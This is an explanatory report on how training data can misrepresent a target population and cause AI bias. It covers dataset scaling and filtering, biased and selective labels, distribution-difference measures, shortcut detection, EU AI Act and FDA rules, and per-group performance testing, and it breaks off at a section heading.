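A larger dataset can improve a model on rare examples without noticeably raising its benchmark scores. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared datasets of 1, 10 and 100 billion image–caption pairs. Every model was trained on 100 billion examples, so those with smaller datasets saw the same pairs repeatedly. Increasing the dataset from 10 to 100 billion pairs raised the largest model's ImageNet accuracy only from 74.4% to 75.1%, and there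 was no significant improvement across the Western benchmarks. But the model's accuracy at guessing where a Dollar Street photograph was taken, after ten examples from each place, rose from 40.9% to 46.3%.

The larger dataset did little for the poorest households. The income gap on Dollar Street changed by less than one point for each of the three model sizes, and it grew for one of them, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger dataset reduced performance differences between groups.

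They also tested a common quality filter, which uses an existing model to score how well each caption fits its image and discards the pairs with low scores. They compared 5 billion filtered English pairs with 5 billion English pairs chosen at random. The filter cut the average error on Western benchmarks from 23.2% to 22.1%, but raised it on tests of cultural diversity from 49.5% to 55.0%. The second average combines two kinds of test, and the filter affected them very differently:

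| Average error | Random English pairs | Filtered English pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects and landmarks worldwide | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Guessing where a photograph was taken | 65.7% | 74.9% |

Guessing the location shows whether a model has learned how places differ, but few people would use a model for that. The loss in recognising things was under two points, not much more than the gain on the Western benchmarks.

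A larger model does not make up for missing data either. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) compared two sizes of a model that marks the part of an image a phrase describes. It measured how much the areas marked for phrases in other languages overlapped with those marked for the same phrases in English. With the larger model, the overlap rose by 0.03–0.04 for Arabic and Chinese, which are common in the training data, but fell by 0.06 for Basque and 0.08 for Luxembourgish, which are rare there. Italian was an exception, since its overlap fell by 0.04 although it is not rare.

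### Benchmark progress and geographic gaps

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues compared 98 image models, from early ones to the best then available, in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023). Models with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on Dollar Street photographs from Europe and Africa, but accuracy improved almost twice as fast on the European photographs. The accuracy gap between the two continents was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

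Part of that increase is unavoidable, because a model that recognises very little anywhere cannot have a large gap. Among more capable models, the increase was smaller. The gap between the best and worst regions averaged 14.5 points for ResNets, an older family of models, and was 17.0 points for the best vision–language model. On GeoDE, which has photographs of similar quality from each region, ImageNet accuracy did not predict the size of the gap. Progress on the benchmark may therefore leave models less accurate in some regions than in others, but it also made them more accurate in Africa. The English filter, by contrast, lowered accuracy on world landmarks.

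### When diversity and benchmark scores agree

Filters are popular partly because they remove real errors. Many captions on the web have nothing to do with their images. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, worked out the cost of such mismatches for a simplified linear model. Let n be the number of pairs and η the fraction that match. Ignoring constants, the error without a filter is

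1/(η√n),

and the error after filtering is at most

1/√(ηn),

provided that η is not too small. With a million pairs of which half match, training without a filter is about as good as training on 250,000 correct pairs. With a filter, it is as good as training on 500,000.

The calculation assumes that mismatches occur at random. A real filter may also discard correct captions because the scoring model does not understand them. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence of this from 128 million image-caption pairs collected from the web. About a third of the captions were in English, but most of the highest-scoring captions were English. After the researchers translated every caption into English and scored the pairs again, most of the highest-scoring captions had originally been in other languages. The images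 had not changed, so many of the low scores must have been due to the language.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained one model on the pairs that passed the filter with their original captions, and another on those plus the pairs that passed after translation. The second model was more accurate even on ImageNet, at 33.6% compared with 31.6%. With ten times as much training, the difference grew to 4.2 points. On GeoDE, the translated data improved results in every region, most of all in Africa.

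This seems to contradict the Google DeepMind experiment, in which English-only data gave the better ImageNet score. The amount of data probably explains part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues' best English-only set had only 16 million pairs, so translation added many useful new images. Pouget and colleagues had billions of pairs, and each global example replaced an English one closer to the benchmark.

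The order of training mattered even in the experiment by Pouget and colleagues. A model trained on global data for five sixths of the time and then on English data reached 70.3% accuracy on ImageNet, practically the same as a model trained only on English data. It recognised 45.9% of world landmarks, two percentage points more than the English-only model but nearly four fewer than the model trained only on global data. Starting with global data therefore barely affected the benchmark score, but switching to English data lost some of the possible improvement in landmark recognition.

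Meta notes in presenting its model Meta CLIP 2 that earlier multilingual models usually did worse than English-only ones on English benchmarks. But the largest version of Meta CLIP 2, trained on worldwide data, scored 0.8 points higher on ImageNet than its English-only counterpart. Diverse data therefore doesn't always lower benchmark scores. The effect depends on how much data and computing power a developer has, and on how the filter treats unfamiliar examples.

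### Biased labels

A model learns to predict the labels recorded in its training data, which may differ from what its users want to know. If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, the model can learn the error too. Its wrong predictions are then scored as correct, because the test labels were recorded in the same way.

Many US health systems have used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. One widely used algorithm scored patients by predicting how much their care would cost in the coming year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital.

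The score predicted cost well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

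The difference arose because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on other patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Unequal access to care is one reason. The algorithm predicted these lower costs correctly, and the hospital then treated low cost as a sign of good health.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated the effect of replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. Black patients would then make up 46.5% of those above the threshold, up from 17.7%. Training on more patients or a more representative sample would not have corrected the score, because the cost records would have had the same bias.

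The choice of label made a large difference to the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, even with the same patients and input data. When the researchers trained new models, that share was 14.1% if the model predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted the number of chronic conditions. Each model could be accurate at predicting its own label, so choosing between them requires a judgement about who the programme is for.

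### Outcomes recorded for only some people

Sometimes the label is missing because of an earlier decision. Police learn whether someone is carrying a weapon only if they search them, and a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends the money. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

A developer may treat the missing outcomes as negative. Suppose there are 10,000 people in each of two groups, and 4% of each group carry a weapon. Police search 2,000 people in group A and 500 in group B, choosing at random within each group. They find 80 weapons in group A and 20 in group B. If the developer counts everyone who wasn't searched as unarmed, the recorded rate of weapon carrying will be 0.8% in group A and 0.2% in group B. A model trained on these data will predict that people in group A are four times as likely to carry a weapon, and it will be calibrated on a test set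 from the same records. If police then search more people in group A, the difference will be larger in the next set of records.

The developer could avoid this error by using data only from the people whom police searched, because 4% of those searched in each group were armed. This works only because police chose whom to search at random. Loan officers do not choose borrowers at random, and they often know things about applicants that are not in the data.

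Suppose 200 people with little credit history apply for a loan. An officer interviews them and approves the 40 who seem most reliable, of whom 4 fail to repay. Of the 160 the officer turns down, 64 would have failed to repay. The data contains nothing from the interviews, so a model trained on approved loans predicts a 10% risk of default for people with little credit history. If the bank replaced the officer with the model and lent to all 200, 68 would default, or 34%. A test on past loans would still show a risk of 10%, however many loans it included, because the bank has no repayment records for the people it turned down.

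## Comparing the training data with the target population

A developer can look for many of these problems before training a model by comparing the data with the target population. The comparison starts from a written description of that population, because a word like "patients" or "applicants" is too vague to check the data against.

### Describing the target population

The description of the target population should state who the people are, where and when the system will be used, and what equipment will record the data. For a skin-lesion model, it might be "adults with a suspicious mole whom family doctors in Leeds refer from 2027 onwards, and whose mole a nurse photographs with a phone". Each part can rule out data that otherwise look suitable. For example, images from a hospital's specialised skin camera don't fit this description, even if the patients do, because the equipment is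 different.

The developer then needs a reference, meaning figures or records that describe this population. A census gives reliable figures for age and sex, but it covers all residents, and people with a suspicious mole tend to be older than residents overall. A disease registry covers only patients with a diagnosis. A sample of recent users is often the closest match, and it is the only one of the three likely to include the photographs, but it leaves out people who could not get an appointment. For a hiring tool, the reference should be recent applicants, because staff records cover only people the company hired.

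Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note that it is easier to dismiss a sample as unrepresentative than to prove that it is representative. One large mismatch shows that the sample is not a miniature of the population. A match on every recorded trait is weaker evidence, because the sample may still differ in ways nobody recorded.

### Measures of difference

In the running example, the training data are 95% group A and 5% group B, and the target population is 60% group A and 40% group B. The table shows this difference on five measures.

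| Measure | Running example | Value if the two match |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.35 | 0 |
| Population stability index | 0.89 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.37 | 0 |
| Earth mover's distance, with A and B one unit apart | 0.35 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the best classifier test | 67.5% | 50% |

Let pᵢ be group i's share of the training data and qᵢ its share of the target population. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

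½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35.

This distance is the fraction of the training data that the developer would have to replace to match the target population's mix. If accuracy within each group stays the same, a change of mix can alter overall accuracy by at most the distance multiplied by the gap between the best and worst groups. With two groups, the change is exactly that amount. Model 1 in the running example had a gap of 26 points between the groups, so it loses 0.35 × 26 = 9.1 points. Model 2 had a gap of 5 points and loses only 1.8, so the distance alone is not enough to judge how much a mismatch matters.

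The population stability index also takes account of the ratio between the two shares:

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) = 0.35 × ln(0.95 / 0.60) − 0.35 × ln(0.05 / 0.40) = 0.16 + 0.73 = 0.89.

Lenders use this index to check whether new applicants still resemble the people in the data behind a credit score, and they usually treat a value of about 0.2 as an alarm. Most of the 0.89 comes from group B, whose share of the training data is an eighth of its share of the population. If the training data were 70:30 and the population 35:65, the total variation distance would still be 0.35, but the index would be 0.51. The index is infinite if a group is missing from either the training data or the population, so analysts often merge small groups before calculating it.

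The alarm level does not depend on sample size. If an analyst draws samples of n and m people from the same population and sorts them into k categories, the index will average about (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m) by chance. With ten age bands and 100 people in each sample, that average is 0.18, almost enough to raise an alarm. With 10,000 people in each, it is 0.002.

The Jensen–Shannon distance stays finite when a group is missing because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no overlap. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that calculates this distance for every pair of hospitals or time periods in a dataset. The software draws a map on which similar hospitals lie close together, and scores each hospital by how far it lies from the others. A developer pooling data from ten hospitals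 can use the map to find one that records its patients differently.

None of these three measures accounts for how far apart two categories are. Suppose half of a target population is aged 40 and half 70. In one dataset, half the people are 40 and half are 65. In another, half are 20 and half are 40. If each age is a separate category, the total variation distance is 0.5 for both datasets. The earth mover's distance is the smallest average amount by which values must change to turn one distribution into the other. It is 2.5 years for the first dataset and 25 years for the second. This distance is in the units of the trait, so a developer cannot directly compare a distance for age with one for blood pressure.

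### The classifier test

A developer who has real cases from the target population can train a model to tell them apart from the training data. This method can compare images, text or hundreds of variables at once. The developer mixes equal numbers of cases from the two sources, labels each case with its source, and holds some out to test the model. If the model's accuracy on the held-out cases is no better than 50%, it has detected no difference between the sources.

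In the running example, with group as the only input, the best rule is to guess "training" for group A and "target" for group B. It is right for 95% of the training cases and 40% of the target cases, an average of 67.5%. In general, the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + the total variation distance between the two sources), so high accuracy shows that they differ substantially. Low accuracy may only mean that the model was too simple or had too few examples.

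A model could separate the two sources with high accuracy, or even perfectly, because of a difference that doesn't matter, such as one hospital saving its images in a different file format. The developer has to find out which features the model relied on, remove the harmless ones and repeat the test. The test can also miss a change in the relationship between input and label, unless the label is among the inputs.

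### Combinations of traits

Training data can match the target population on each trait separately and still leave out some kinds of people. In the following example, half of the people in each column are women, and half are over 60.

| | Training data | Target population |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 60 or under | 50% | 25% |
| Women over 60 | 0% | 25% |
| Men aged 60 or under | 0% | 25% |
| Men over 60 | 50% | 25% |

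The total variation distance is 0 for sex alone and for age alone, but 0.5 for the two together. A classifier test can also miss this problem. A logistic regression that only adds separate effects of sex and age would do no better than chance, while a decision tree that can combine them would reach 75% accuracy.

Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, five age bands, six skin types and four hospitals make 240 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 people would average about 42 in each, with far fewer in many. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite researchers who tried to balance the people shown in ImageNet but could balance only one trait at a time, because combining traits such as race and gender left too few images. A practical audit checks the combinations that specialists expect to matter, such as age and sex for stroke, and uses a classifier test to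 look for others.

The software by Fernández-Narro and colleagues instead compresses many variables into two or three dimensions so that people can plot them. They accept that this loses some information, and the loss could hide a rare combination of values. The software can also compare cases with the same label, which is useful for melanoma because the proportion of advanced tumours can differ between the training data and the clinic even if the patients' ages and the prevalence of melanoma are the same.

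### Missing and uncertain attributes

Developers often cannot make the comparison because nobody recorded the trait. In *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias*, Carey cites a study of 23 public chest X-ray datasets, which found that only 17% of participants had reported their race or ethnicity. Finished products can also be hard to check. HMP Global Learning Network reports limited transparency about the demographic data behind 24 AI devices for dementia that US regulators had authorised.

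Leaving out people with missing records can give a very misleading answer. Suppose 17% of people have a recorded ethnicity, and 10% of those are Black. The true Black share of the dataset could be anything from 1.7%, if none of the others are Black, to 84.7%, if all of them are. The records are unlikely to be missing at random, since some hospitals ask about ethnicity more often than others. Asking a random sample of 400 people from the dataset their ethnicity would narrow the range to about three percentage points either side of the estimate, if nearly all of them answered.

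Even when a dataset records a trait, it may measure it poorly. Dermatology datasets often use the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types according to how it reacts to sunlight. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026), a review of 87 publications, notes that the scale was not meant as a general measure of skin tone, and that researchers have questioned whether it is valid and repeatable enough for testing fairness. If two people label the same photographs differently, part of an apparent mismatch between datasets may come from the labelling. The developer can estimate how much by having the same people label a sample from both datasets without knowing which dataset each photograph came from.

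Some developers infer a missing trait, for example by using software to guess ethnicity from names. Suppose the software recognises 90% of people in group B but also assigns 5% of group A to group B. In the training data of the running example, it would put group B's share at 0.90 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.25%, almost twice the true figure. A developer who knows the error rates can correct this:

true share = (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 5%.

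The correction works only if the error rates are accurate for this dataset, and names that identify a group well in one country may not do so in another.

Correcting group B's share does not correct the software's labels for individuals. Only 49% of the people it assigns to group B belong to it. If the software's mistakes are unrelated to model 1's diagnostic mistakes, model 1 will appear to be 83% accurate on group B, although its true accuracy there is 70%. Using inferred traits can therefore hide most of a real gap in performance.

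### Checking for shortcuts

A dataset that matches the population on age, sex and ethnicity can still contain shortcuts. An attribute such as the type of X-ray machine is a risk if it predicts the label and a model can detect it in the input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that measures both properties. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, developed the tool. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its formal publication in July 2026.

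The first property, utility, is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the earlier pneumonia example, half of the patients were ill, so the uncertainty about each diagnosis was 1 bit. The portable machine took 90% of the pneumonia images and 10% of the healthy ones. Knowing the machine reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so its utility is 0.53. The shadow on the lung has a utility of only 0.28. At the second hospital, where staff used both machines equally for ill and healthy people, the machine's utility is zero. G-AUDIT also adjusts its figures for chance and for the number of categories.

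The tool measures the second property, detectability, by training a model to predict the attribute from the input (for example, which machine produced an image). It then calculates how much information the model's cross-validated predictions give about the true attribute.

If pneumonia changes the image and most people with pneumonia have a portable X-ray, a model could predict which type of machine was used by detecting the disease. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate models for ill and healthy people. It does not do this when the recorded data influence the outcome, because splitting by outcome could create a false link. For example, among patients who died, those without serious wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated among patients overall.

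Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with malignancy as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

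The year and the image's original size were the greatest risks, although the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the test. These attributes probably reveal the camera or the clinic. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives an example. Images from a cancer clinic often include a ruler because doctors track the growth of tumours. The clinic may also have a different camera from a general skin clinic, so a model can learn to associate the ruler and the camera with cancer.

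For an attribute with two values and a label split evenly, a utility of 0.05 would mean that the attribute matched the label in about 63% of cases. To test how much such a link could reduce performance, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, varied how closely it matched the label, and trained a model each time. They then tested each model on images with the link reversed. When the mark had the same utility as the real attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and the link was reversed for every test image.

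The utility of zero for skin colour means that skin colour did not predict malignancy in these data, so it was not a useful shortcut. The utility would also be zero if only 1% of the images showed dark skin, provided the rate of malignancy were the same for all skin colours. The developer therefore still needs to compare the collection with the target population to find out whether it has enough images of dark skin.

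A reassuring result for race or sex can also be misleading if another attribute is closely linked to them. The researchers ran G-AUDIT on 5,201 passages from medical records, in which models had to recognise stigmatising language about patients. Clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in two of the three tasks. But in that hospital system all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

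In a third test, on 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as the absence of a temperature reading. Staff may skip a test because of how ill a patient seems, so a model can use the missing value as a shortcut.

A specialist has to interpret the scores, because a feature the model should use can also score highly on both properties, as the lung shadow in the pneumonia example would. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, reliably found barely visible marks that researchers had inserted into images. This is good evidence that the method can detect known attributes, but it cannot assess an attribute that nobody recorded. The scrambling test by Ong Ly and colleagues does not need recorded attributes, but it shows only that some shortcut may exist, without identifying it.

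### Documenting the audit

Later users need a record of the audit to judge whether the data suit their own population. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a 2026 review, found no established checklist for judging public medical imaging datasets as training material, so it adapted one from three related tools. When a dataset's documentation gave too little information about a possible bias, the review recorded the rating as "not available". This is a sensible rule for any audit, because readers can mistake a blank entry for the absence of a problem.

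For health data, the STANDING Together recommendations address the same need, and Alluhaibi describes their focus as transparent dataset documentation. They are voluntary, and documentation is still uneven. Alluhaibi scored the 87 publications on ten items drawn from these recommendations and three other guidelines. The average was 4.6, and only seven publications described monitoring fairness after release. Not every item applied to some of the reviews and methods papers among the 87, so the average probably understates how well developers report their own models.

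Article 10(2) of the EU AI Act gives a more detailed list of the subjects that a developer's data practices must cover for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The table shows what a record might contain for a diagnostic model based on the running example.

| Subject in Article 10(2) | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Design choices | The model predicts a diagnosis, not the cost of care |
| Collection and origin | Records from two hospitals, 2022–2025, originally for treatment |
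| Preparation | Two doctors labelled each case and a third settled disagreements |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | A diagnosis within 30 days stands for illness at the first visit |
| Availability, quantity and suitability | 10,000 cases, including 500 from group B |
| Possible biases | Group B is 5% of the data and 40% of the target population |
| Measures against bias | Recruitment at a third hospital; separate results for each group |
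| Gaps in the data | Ethnicity unknown for 30% of cases |

### The EU AI Act

The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* also requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and must reflect the place and circumstances of use as far as its purpose requires. A combination of datasets can meet these requirements even if no single one does.

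The article gives no numerical limit, so a population stability index of 0.89 is not by itself a breach. It also does not specify whether "representative" means a miniature of the target population or coverage of it. The duty to look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights suggests that matching the population's proportions would not be enough if a small group had too few examples for the model to learn from.

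These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and many police uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 10, provided it never changed the design significantly.

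The same regulation changed the rules on using sensitive data to look for bias. EU data-protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, health and sexual orientation but not age or sex. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines the resulting conflict with non-discrimination law, which arises because a developer may need to know people's ethnicity to discover that a system treats them unfairly. Article 10(5) of the original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a has replaced it and already applies, so developers can prepare before their duties begin.

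Under Article 4a, the processing must be strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias, and the developer must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
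- The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Written records explain why the processing was necessary.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls strict necessity a high legal hurdle and says that organisations must keep checking whether they still need the data. It gives a dating app as an example of a system that could not use the exception under the earlier rule, because it was not high-risk. Article 4a now extends the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI without developing it, if the possible bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. It does not require them to look for bias.

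Two of the conditions could make an audit harder. The ban on access by other parties appears to prevent a developer from sending the records to an outside auditor, and the duty to delete them means the developer may have to collect new ones to repeat the comparison later.

Developers must also include a post-release monitoring plan in the technical documentation for high-risk systems. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans.

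### FDA guidance

The US FDA requires developers to train medical AI on data that reflect the device's intended population, according to MedTech Dive. In January 2025, the agency issued more detailed draft guidance that covers the whole life of a device, including how to manage data and what to submit to the agency (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *AI as health care* that the FDA increasingly expects developers to test performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor for drift.

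The FDA has not yet published the final version. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027, and the FDA has put the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how developers should monitor them after release.

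A developer who finds a gap in the training data after approval may want to retrain the model. Changes to a device that has gone through the FDA's full approval process generally need a further application, unless the developer has agreed a plan for those changes with the FDA in advance and the device remains safe and effective. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the guidance's recommendations are not binding. The plan must include performance requirements for the changes, which could include a minimum sensitivity for a group missing from the original data.

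## Measuring performance for each group

Comparing the data with the target population shows which groups a model may have learned too little about. To find out whether it performs worse for them, the developer has to test it on each group separately. Few developers publish the results. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of FDA-approved AI medical devices, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with information on age groups.

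The developer first chooses the groups to compare and the type of error that matters most for the intended use. They then measure that error in each group, with an uncertainty interval, and recalculate the overall error, weighting each group by its share of the target population.

### Choosing the groups

The developer should write down the groups before seeing any results, because a large test set will almost always contain some group on which the system does badly by chance. The list should include groups that are scarce in the training data and groups that specialists expect to be difficult.

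Some of the most important groups are not demographic. Ivanovic and colleagues describe a Dutch test of a skin-cancer app on 785 lesions, in which sensitivity was 91% on iPhones and 83% on Android phones. Bissoto and colleagues tested a model that looks for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was 59% when the beam entered through the patient's back and 46% when it entered through the chest, which magnifies the outline of the heart. Sensitivity differed by only two percentage points between men and women.

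Combinations of traits need their own tests. An example is the earlier finding that AI cleared almost none of the harmless lesions on Black patients' hands and feet. Mitre, Hosein and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatoscopic features and potential pitfalls of artificial intelligence–based analysis*, tested the winner of a 2020 skin-cancer contest on 249 lesions from 100 patients. Ivanovic and colleagues give its specificity by location, with sensitivity set at 95%:

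| Lesions | Harmless lesions correctly cleared |
|---|---|
| Black patients, palms and soles | 4.3% |
| Black patients, backs of hands and feet | 1.4% |
| Black patients, nails | 0% |
| Earlier test, mostly White patients | 37.4% |

A doctor who followed the algorithm would have treated nearly all of the Black patients' lesions as suspicious. Unless the lesions in the earlier test were also on the hands and feet, these figures cannot be used to separate the effect of skin colour from that of the lesion's position. Separating them would require testing White patients with lesions on their hands and feet, and Black patients with lesions elsewhere. Because the Black patients' lesions were harmless, the study could not measure how many melanomas the algorithm misses in Black patients.

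In hiring, the groups have to be compared within each job. General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, reports on a Stanford-led study of pymetrics, a platform that assesses job applicants. Earlier audits had pooled the outcomes and found no significant racial disparities. A made-up example shows how pooling can hide them:

| | Group A: applicants who advanced | Group B: applicants who advanced |
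|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 400 of 500 (80%) | 525 of 750 (70%) |
| Position 2 | 200 of 500 (40%) | 75 of 250 (30%) |
| Both positions | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

Group B does worse in both positions, but more of its members applied for the job that is easier to get, so the totals are equal. If group B had advanced at group A's rate in each position, 100 more of its applicants would have advanced. The Stanford-led team did a similar calculation, comparing each racial group with the group that had the highest selection rate for the same position. It found that about 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced at that higher rate.

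This method can overstate the shortfall when a position has few applicants, because the highest group's rate is then partly due to chance. It also doesn't measure how often the tool was wrong about people, since it only compares how often they advanced. Nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, which is the selective labels problem again.

### Choosing the error

Developers should compare groups on the worst error for the application, which is usually a missed cancer in cancer screening (measured by sensitivity) and a false match in a police face search. Comparing accuracy alone can reverse the conclusion about which group the model serves worse. In the test of enlarged hearts, accuracy for Black patients was 3 points below average, but the model missed a smaller share of those who had the condition (sensitivity was 13 points above average) and raised false alarms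 about a larger share of those who did not (specificity was 5 points below average).

Studies of AI models that listen to speech also show that the bias a tester finds depends on what they measure. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), another AI model judged the answers that speech models gave to people with six accents. It rated the two answers equally respectful in 88% of comparisons, so a test of politeness would have found almost no bias. But for one of the speech models, the average helpfulness score was 0.59 points lower for Eastern European accents than for Southern British ones. Answers to speakers with Eastern European accents also won only 31.6% of head-to-head comparisons, the lowest share of any accent. When the judge picked the best and worst answer from a set, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English, so the size of the bias is still uncertain.

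Measured bias also depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much a speaker's accent changed the output of audio models on five tasks. On one collection of recordings, the average bias score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. A company that wants to use a model to score interviews should therefore test it for bias on that task. Even with the lower bias score, the scoring may still be unfair, since a small shift can decide who is rejected when many applicants have similar scores. The recordings came from only 24 speakers, so the results for each accent depend on a few voices. But ranking the models by bias gave a similar order on a second collection, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

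### Intervals and sample size

Suppose a model catches 27 of the 30 true cases in a group. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 30 patients might give a rather different figure. The simplest 95% interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which here runs from 79% to 101%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured share, n the number of true cases, and z = 1.96. It gives a range of 74% to 97%. The model could be missing one case in four or one in thirty. Even if it had caught all 30, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

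To plan a test, the developer can turn the simple formula around. For a margin of m either side of the estimate,

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m².

With an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, n is 139. This counts only true cases, so at a prevalence of 5% the developer needs about 2,780 people from the group. Finding a difference between two groups requires a larger sample. The last two rows of the table give the numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level.

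| Purpose | True cases in each group | People in each group at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 10 points | 35 | 700 |
| Measure it to within 5 points | 139 | 2,780 |
| Measure it to within 3 points | 385 | 7,700 |
| Detect a gap between 90% and 80% | 197 | 3,940 |
| Detect a gap between 90% and 85% | 683 | 13,660 |

If group B makes up 5% of patients, a random sample would need about 55,600 people to include 139 true cases from group B. Deliberately recruiting people from group B, or looking for patients who already have a diagnosis, is much cheaper, although diagnosed cases are often easier to detect.

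The formulas also assume that the cases are independent. Two lesions on the same patient are usually more alike than lesions on two different people, so they add less information. With an average of k lesions per patient and a correlation of r between them, n lesions give about as much information as n/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. If r were 0.5, the 249 lesions in the study by Mitre and colleagues would be equivalent to about 143 independent ones.

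### Many groups and false alarms

If a model works equally well for everyone, a developer who runs independent tests on 20 groups at the 5% level still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Differences due to chance can also be large. If the true sensitivity is 90% in all 20 groups and each has 30 true cases, there is a 78% chance that at least one group will have a measured sensitivity of 80% or less.

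The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the test for each of the 20 groups would use a level of 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting a gap of a given size takes almost twice as many cases. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × (its rank)/m, and flags that result and every result ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged results should be false alarms.

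Strict corrections make sense for announcing a discovery. In a safety check, a false alarm leads to another test, while a missed gap may harm patients for years. A developer can therefore use a lenient threshold to flag groups, then test the system again on new people from those groups. If a group's poor first result was due to chance, its second will probably be better.

Finding no significant gap does not prove that the system performs equally well for the groups. With 139 true cases in each of two groups and a measured sensitivity of 90% in both, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −7 to +7 points. The developer would need about 277 true cases in each group to rule out a gap of more than 5 points in either direction.

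### A test across skin tones

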